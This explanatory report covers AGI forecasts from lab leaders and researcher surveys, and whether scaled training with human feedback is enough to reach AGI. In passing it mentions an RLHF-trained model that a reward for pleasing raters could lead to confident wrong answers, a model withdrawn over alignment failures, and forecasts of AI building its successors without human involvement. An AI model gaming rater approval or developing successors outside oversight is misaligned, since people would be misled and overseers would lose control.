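# When AI developers and researchers expect artificial general intelligence, and whether scaled training with human feedback is enough to reach it

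## What is being predicted, and what training with human feedback is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all hope to build it, and their leaders now give dates for its arrival. People publicly disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether current methods can reach it or something new must be invented first. Developers currently train very large neural networks on text and then refine them by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Someone who doubts that these methods are enough may still expect AGI soon because they expect the missing invention soon. The answers to both questions also depend on what counts as AGI, and the people making the predictions disagree about that.

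### Definitions of AGI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition of artificial general intelligence to work on international security in 1997. It covered systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's charter gives a definition that is more familiar today: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures paid work, so creativity counts only as far as somebody pays for it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the wording doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Their study, for the research organisation RAND, synthesises other people's forecasts, and language models drafted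 most of its text, so it is more useful as a summary of positions than as evidence for any of them.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he stressed that a system must have all the cognitive abilities people have. It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove one, or a theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, or a new genre of art. He also asked for physical skill of the kind athletes show. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes a test he has proposed for scientific ability, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

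Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg would accept that a system had reached AGI if it passed all the typical human tasks and teams with full access to its details then spent months looking for a weakness without finding one.

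Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on a computer for days or weeks. At Davos in January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he spoke more loosely of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks".

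Surveys of researchers use their own milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the largest recent survey, it means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues record that an older survey used the same name for a weaker milestone, machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Small changes in definition can make a large difference to forecasts. In the recent survey, the median forecast for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, uses another definition with four conditions, one of which concerns robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition too strict, because robotics lags behind, and also too lax, because a model could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

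Suppose a developer builds a system that works only through a computer. It does the work of programmers, accountants, lawyers and administrators better than the people now in those jobs, for weeks at a time without supervision. Those jobs make up a little over half the value of all paid work. The system cannot control a robot, and it has never produced a scientific theory of its own.

| Milestone | What it asks for | Does the example system reach it? |
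|---|---|---|
| AGI in the charter of OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Yes, by a small margin |
| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Probably, if months of searching turn up no weak point |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Above Nobel level in most relevant fields | Doubtful: it beats ordinary professionals, which is a lower bar |
| Legg's full AGI | The whole range of human cognition | No, for want of new theories |
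| Hassabis's AGI | All human cognitive abilities, and physical skill | No, on both counts |
| HLMI in the recent survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | No: it cannot lay bricks |

Real systems are uneven in the same way. Sarma and colleagues cite a scheme by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten domains of general intelligence, based on a standard psychological model. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A system could score 57% overall with superhuman results in one domain and almost nothing in another, so the total is a poor guide to how near a system is to any single milestone in the table.

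People already disagree over whether AGI is here. In the Davos conversation, the interviewer told Hassabis that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wished everyone could agree that the field had "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become a marketing term. By September 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI had been achieved, and Legg called this premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg (2009) had earlier predicted, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came.

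Forecasters also predict different stages of a technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to adopt electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may be a bad guide. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 could both be right. However, Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so differences of definition do not explain all the disagreement.

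### How to read a forecast

A serious forecast spreads probability over many dates, but the public usually hears only one number from it. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. Some forecasters give the date for another percentage instead. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on Metaculus put a 25% chance on AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so a headline about the same forecast could give either year.

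The most likely year, or mode, is the single year that gets more probability than any other. It usually comes before the median, because AGI cannot arrive before today but may take decades, with no upper limit.

The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median year. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives the number of years T until AGI arrives a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The distribution's peak is at exp(μ − σ²), its median at exp(μ) and its mean at exp(μ + σ²/2). With a median of six years and σ = 0.8, the peak is about 3.2 years out, in early 2030, while the median is the start of 2033 and the mean is in 2035. The forecaster can truthfully call 2030 the most likely year, even though she gives it only about an 11% chance and puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at about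 31%.

The forecast in Legg's 2009 post has the same shape. His most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025 and his mean was 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He explained that the probability he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040 pulled the mean up, and that he had written his beliefs down more carefully rather than become more pessimistic.

Newspapers have compared different kinds of estimate as if they were the same. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, took its title from a most likely year. When the group released a new model, several papers compared that year with the date the model produced with every input at its median, and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians they should have compared. The median of Daniel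 Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so he had become less bullish, but by less than the papers' comparison implied. The post also explains that a single run with every input at its median can give a significantly different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs, so the model's date was not a safe substitute for a median.

Some forecasts are also conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they had not been clear whether their forecasts assumed that nobody would slow development down. From August 2026, they assume that work goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called a "superhuman AI researcher" likely in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company reaches this milestone, which is narrower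 than AGI, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

Assuming no slowdown in AI development can make a forecast much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Her median date is therefore before the end of 2028 if she assumes no slowdown, but after it if she allows for the possibility of one. If governments did impose a slowdown and the milestone wasn't reached by the end of 2028, that would not refute her no-slowdown forecast, which would then be hard to test.

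### How developers train a frontier model

The recipe has several stages, and a single question, the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, helps to tell them apart.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text and other data, and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training lowers the average of −log p(token | everything before it). The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Pretraining gives the model most of its general knowledge, but it does not make it an assistant. Given the question about odd numbers, a pretrained model may well continue with more exam questions, because such texts often continue that way. Developers are still improving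 pretraining. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing development.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the network to imitate good responses that people have written or selected for many kinds of request. The model now answers the question, though it may do so clumsily or wrongly. For many requests, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

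Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability to recognise. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The first model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more frequent. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. For the odd numbers, a clear and courteous explanation would score well, but a confident wrong one might too if the people who made the comparisons had not checked the sum.

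In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. The model works through the problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, 10,000, and the reward depends on whether they match. For software, the check may be a set of tests the code must pass. Nobody needs to judge the style of the answer or the steps that led to it. This makes the reward harder to earn with an answer that merely pleases a judge, and the check is easy to repeat, but the method only works for tasks that can be checked automatically.

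Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, without changing its weights. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or make several attempts and choose among them. RLVR and long reasoning work well together, since a model rewarded for correct final answers can learn to check its work and start again. Developers also run models inside software, called scaffolding, that lets them call tools, run code and continue through many steps.

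OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made RLVR prominent, and frontier training has relied on it heavily since then. RLHF is still used, especially for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and tone, but "scaled RLHF" no longer describes all of frontier training. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding as the drivers of recent progress, and does not list human feedback separately.

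### Three claims about the recipe

The claim that "this kind of training" is enough can therefore mean at least three things. The strict claim is that scaling up pretraining and RLHF, with no other kind of reinforcement learning, is enough to reach AGI-level capability. The broad claim is the same but allows any kind of reinforcement learning, including RLVR. The alignment claim is that scaled RLHF is enough to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend.

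Anyone who accepts the strict claim has to accept the broad one, because RLHF is one kind of reinforcement learning. But an engineer who thinks the recent gains in mathematics and programming came from automatic checks may be confident of the broad claim and consider the strict one false or out of date. Each claim also depends on the definition of AGI. The desk-bound system in the example above would confirm the broad claim under the definition in OpenAI's charter, but leave it unproven under Hassabis's.

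An early forecast for AGI does not show whether the forecaster thinks scaled training with human feedback is enough to reach it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports both Hassabis's forecast of two to three years and the problems he considers unsolved: models do not keep learning from new experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they reason inconsistently. His forecast is consistent with expecting either more of the same training or new methods to fix these problems.

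The alignment claim is the most visibly separate from the other two. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led early work on RLHF, expects very rapid progress very soon, but he also wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better place, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He is confident about capability but has serious doubts about control. Someone could also coherently hold the opposite view, that human feedback keeps a model well behaved at any scale but adds little to what it can do. In autumn 2026, OpenAI pulled what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, as Zvi reports in *AI #188*. The episode shows that a leading developer considered a model capable enough to sell but not well behaved enough to release. It doesn't show that RLHF in particular was at fault, because frontier models go through several kinds of training.

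## What laboratory leaders and researchers have predicted

The heads of the leading American laboratories mostly expect AGI, or something close to it, before 2030. Some well-known researchers think it will take longer, and others doubt that current methods will reach it. The table lists the earliest forecasts first, but they are not all directly comparable, because one is a company target and another holds only if a trend continues.

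| Speaker | Date of statement | Forecast | What would arrive | Reason or condition given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | August 2026 | End of 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | Progress sped up sharply in 2026 (said in December) |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI | – |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | June 2026 | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Powerful AI | If capability keeps rising with computing power as it has so far |
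| Elon Musk, head of xAI | September 2026 | End of 2027 or 2028 | AI that outperforms people in every field | Fast growth in AI hardware (said in 2024) |
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | An internal target |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | About 60% by the end of 2028 | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | – |
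| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Two to three years | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Progress in AI agents |
| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person | New research needed, not only more scale |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | About ten years | AGI | Agents of the time worked poorly |
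| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Mid-2026 | Not this decade | AGI as Hassabis defined it at Davos | Systems lack the abilities Hassabis listed |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | February 2025 | No date | Human-level AI | Scaling up language models will not produce it |

### Forecasts of a few years

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. The forecast will be hard to check, because Altman would be the judge and outsiders may never see the system. On 1 December he told an audience at Amazon's cloud conference that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's account of the talk, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), contains no date for AGI.

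Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told investors that same August that the industry had already achieved AGI for many tasks. A Chinese article, 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), links his remark to the perfect score an Nvidia system had just earned on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. François Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, so its result was not a perfect score on the benchmark. Huang's claim about "many tasks" also falls short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

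In October 2025 Altman and Pachocki also announced two internal goals for automating OpenAI's research. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* lists the first, a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. The second was to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher, which Pachocki described as a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Clark's forecast is for a stronger milestone, an AI system that builds its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, he gave this about a 30% chance by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. A company could reach any of these milestones without having AGI in Hassabis's sense, because none of them requires skill outside AI research.

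Press reports have made Amodei sound surer than he is. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out". Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict performance from computing power, data or model size, hold for only another year or two. Notes on one of his interviews, *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, record that he gave a range of one to three years but was 90% confident only that it would arrive within the coming decade.

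Musk's dates have moved in both directions. He once named 2029 for AGI, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares the last two forecasts and concludes that Musk has quietly pushed the date back by two years. The newer forecast is also bolder, since being superhuman at all digital work is a higher bar than being smarter than one person. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, reports that in September Musk widened the forecast again to cover all fields and allowed for 2028.

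Legg's forecast has changed much less. In 2009 his mean date for roughly human-level AGI was 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, and then at 65%. Other executives have expressed confidence without naming a year. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", and Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, called AGI a certainty that September.

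### Longer forecasts and doubts

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start his own laboratory, gave a range of 5 to 20 years in November 2025, or late 2030 to 2045. Two months later, Hassabis said 5 to 10 years. Their ranges overlap by about five years, although people usually count Sutskever among the doubters and Hassabis among the optimists.

Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, thought in October 2025 that AGI would take about another decade, and he was scathing about the quality of existing systems. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* recounts that by December he had tried new coding agents and was comparing their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports, he wrote that a small group of professionals was experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He gave no new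 date for AGI with either remark, so the ten-year figure is still his last forecast, though he may no longer hold it.

LeCun doesn't offer a date, but *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that in February 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. LLMs are large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. The magazine Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 as still calling them "not a viable path". Hassabis disagrees. He said in an interview published by CMSWire that the only debate in his mind was whether these models would be a key component of AGI or the only component.

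Marcus accepts the definition of artificial general intelligence that Hassabis gave at Davos, but does not expect a system that meets it this decade. He twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, once against each forecast, and writes that Musk did not respond to either offer.

### How Hassabis's estimate moved

Hassabis has estimated a date for AGI more often than most of his peers, and outlets report his earlier estimates differently. In early 2025 he told Big Technology that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030, and that anyone who declared AGI in 2025 would probably be doing marketing. According to Tom's Guide, he told Axios in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. He said the same at Davos in January 2026, which put AGI between 2031 and 2036.

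He then quickly moved his estimate earlier. In May 2026 he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Marcus quotes him as saying "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" at Stanford shortly afterwards. In October he told WSJ Magazine that AGI was two to three years away (late 2028 to late 2029) and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

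The magazine gave his previous estimate, from earlier in 2026, as three to five years. The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite longer estimates, from Davos and from a February summit in India, and calls the exact path disputed. The figures can mostly be reconciled. Three to five years from May 2026 gives 2029 to 2031, the same range he gave at Stanford, and the longer estimates came before that. The newsletter The AI Corner gives another estimate, two to five years, in *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, its summary of an interview with Semafor.

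In calendar years, the early end of his range went from 2028 to 2031, then to 2029 and back to 2028. His estimates moved nearer during 2026, but only back to roughly where they began. Some of the movement may come from changes in his definition of AGI. In early 2025 he asked for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. His Davos definition added artistic invention and physical skill, which would take longer. He instead attributed his shorter estimate in May to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and to seeing agents start to work.

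He also told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as the "foothills of the singularity", because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. This shows that he had a purpose beyond describing what he expected, but his comment was about his wording and doesn't show that he shortened the date for effect.

### What insiders can see

The best reason to listen to people inside the laboratories is that they use systems nobody else has. Karpathy estimated in his October post that about 20 million people use frontier language models professionally in programming and mathematics, and that most professionals see only a modest benefit. According to a Business Today headline, only 5,000 people have access to agents that can do years of work in weeks. If these figures are roughly right, almost everyone outside the laboratories is judging AI by weaker systems than the ones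 insiders use.

Some insiders describe what they are already seeing. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the same month that his company was seeing early signs of this process. Outsiders have reason to take such reports seriously, especially when they come from rival companies.

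Access to unreleased models helps much less with long forecasts than with short ones. An engineer can use a model that is months from release to see what customers will be able to do next year, but not to tell how long a missing ability will take to invent. Hassabis had access to Google's unreleased models throughout 2025 and 2026, and the early end of his range still moved by three years in each direction. Inside knowledge should count most for a forecast like Altman's, which looked four months ahead and concerned his own company, although his forecast also reflects what he would like investors to believe.

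### The charge of self-interest

Companies that have spent heavily on computing need people to think the spending will pay off. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argues that their warnings serve the same purpose as their promises. Barfield quotes him as saying that the companies present the technology as so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. Quartz similarly read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement.

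Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. 新智元 argues that Altman has to invoke AGI before OpenAI's own share sale, because he would otherwise face a rival that had listed first, was worth twice as much and made a profit. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that OpenAI now expects to list in 2027.

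A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. She thinks a chief executive would predict this 90% of the time if AGI were going to arrive by then, but also 60% of the time if it were not, because the prediction attracts investors. Hearing the prediction multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises her probability only from 30% to 39%. The same prediction from a second executive with the same motive and similar information should raise it by less.

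Readers might also discount the doubters a little, because Sutskever and LeCun have both founded companies that bet on other approaches, and investors in those companies would like to hear that current methods will stop producing progress.

### Insiders who ask for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei asked for slower progress, which would be odd if leaders gave short forecasts only to raise money. He wanted an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and he noted that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's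 full plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were seeking or raising capital at the time.

Anthropic went beyond agreement and accepted delays to its own work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that by the end of November, the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It also reports Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

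Critics objected to these steps for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules for frontier laboratories would let the established companies write them and shut out newcomers. On this view a slowdown is a commercial strategy, so asking for one doesn't show that a company is sincere. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Anthropic had given up almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) pointed to its promise not to use a new frontier model for research to improve later models during the first 14 days after training. Over the six further generations of Claude that he imagines, the waits would total 84 days.

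Both criticisms have some merit, but Le Pogam's explains the call for legislation better than it explains the delay. Anthropic lost those weeks whether or not Congress passed a law, and lost them around the time of its share sale. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Amodei believes powerful AI is close, though he could be wrong about the date.

Employees' forecasts are better evidence, since employees don't have to raise money for the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his equity had vested, according to NDTV, and warned publicly about the danger of AI. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reports that his warning about the coming months closely resembled Amodei's. Suppose the listener in the earlier example thinks a researcher would give up shares to make such a forecast 30% of the time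 if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Her probability that it is true then rises from 30% to 56%. Tao Lin, who still works at Anthropic, has named the end of 2027. His forecast is weaker evidence than Coxon's warning, because current staff often own shares and may be influenced by their colleagues' views.

### Who joins a laboratory

Another objection is that laboratories attract people who already believe AGI is near, and Coxon's resignation does not answer it. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company pursuing them. Its workforce would then sincerely agree on short timelines, even if nobody there had learned anything that outsiders don't know.

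Legg and Amodei both formed their expectations before founding their companies, so they can't have done so to help sell shares in them. Legg published his forecast in 2009, before DeepMind existed. Amodei told a friend in 2007 that the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses the human brain, would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040*. He entered the field of AI seven years later. Selection therefore explains their views better than self-interest does.

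The number of lab employees who expect AGI soon is a poor guide to whether they are right, because people's expectations affect where they choose to work. If a thousand employees joined because they expected AGI soon, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the reasons they had when they joined, though those reasons may have been good. Likewise, a researcher who thinks current methods are a dead end is more likely to stay at a university or start something else.

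Changes of mind are more informative, because selection can explain a person's initial view but not why he later changed it. Karpathy changed his view within two months, after using new tools himself, and Hassabis shortened his range during 2026 as agents improved. Both were reacting to much the same products, however, so their changes are not fully independent evidence. Todd checked past forecasts and found that company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic.

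## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Most AI researchers neither work for a leading laboratory nor own shares in one. In surveys, they usually give much later dates for human-level AI than laboratory leaders do. Researchers in the latest large survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042, and the median answer from an expert panel in spring 2026 was 2050. These figures are less reliable than they appear, because researchers' answers can shift by decades when the wording of the question changes.

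### Early surveys

Experts have been making forecasts about artificial general intelligence for more than fifty years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews earlier surveys, cites a 1973 survey in which most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll used the weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions.

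The poll's sample was small and rather unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, which was a specialised subject at the time. They were also the most likely to reply, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. The poll therefore probably made the field look more optimistic than it was.

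### The AI Impacts surveys

The survey series now quoted most often began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, an online questionnaire answered by 352 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences. They gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years (by 2061).

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey, run by another team in late 2019, in which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" people can do now by 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that researchers were becoming more optimistic about HLMI before 2020.

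AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The sharpest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the 50% date for HLMI, here in its stronger sense covering every task, moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT appeared between these two surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 738 researchers answered between June and August 2022, and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) adds that the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, provided that science continued without disruption.

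Part of that change could come from the sample. Until 2022 the surveys drew on authors from two publication venues, and in 2023 AI Impacts expanded this to six, according to its *FAQ*. The next survey also used six, so a wider choice of venues cannot explain the further fall to 2042.

AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

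| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nine in ten people did not reply, so the result could be wrong in either direction. Researchers who find AGI interesting may be more likely to answer, as in the poll by Müller and Bostrom, which would make the date too early. But those who ran the survey think it probably under-represents staff at the leading laboratories, which would make the date too late, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

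The wait that researchers expect fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024, a drop of 27 years in about eight. Each round of this series has given an earlier date than the one before, whereas forecasters who had fully allowed for foreseeable progress would revise their dates sometimes earlier and sometimes later. But there have been only three revisions, made by changing groups of people, so they are weak grounds for expecting the next date to be earlier again.

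### How the question changes the answer

The table's last column is a serious problem for anyone using these dates. In December 2024, researchers put the 50% date for machines being able to do all occupations 56 years after the 50% date for HLMI. It should be the same or earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The chance that machines can do all occupations by a given year therefore cannot be lower than the chance of HLMI by that year.

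In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about occupations, so no individual researcher necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the groups were too large for chance differences between them to explain a gap of half a century.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the date for occupations is later because automating them requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the difference is so large but thinks the definitions and question wording may explain some of it. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture the hardest one to automate, such as a surgeon or a judge, while "every task" brings no particular example to mind.

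If so, the HLMI date may be too early, because respondents have not thought about the hard cases. Or the date for occupations may be too late, because a vivid example of a difficult job makes people forget how much else will have changed by the time machines attempt it. Either way, a researcher's answer of 2042 is more a first impression than a worked-out forecast. That date is about 15 years later than the one Amodei thinks likely for powerful AI, so changing the wording of a survey question has made much more difference than asking researchers instead of him.

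The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, either the chance of HLMI by three fixed years or the years by which HLMI reaches three fixed probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. An analyst who averages the curves gets 50% and will report 2047, which hides how widely the three disagree. An analyst who takes the median at each year gets only 45% for 2047 and will report a later date.

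### Whether researchers think current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked researchers about methods rather than dates. In its March 2025 report, AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the accompanying survey. About 67% of respondents worked in universities, and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that only 19% worked for companies. University researchers may face less pressure than laboratory staff to believe in scaling, but most of them can't train models at the largest scale.

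The question comes closest to testing the broad claim, which allows any kind of reinforcement learning. Reasons to doubt the broad claim also apply to the strict one, so the result is evidence against both, but it is not evidence for or against the alignment claim.

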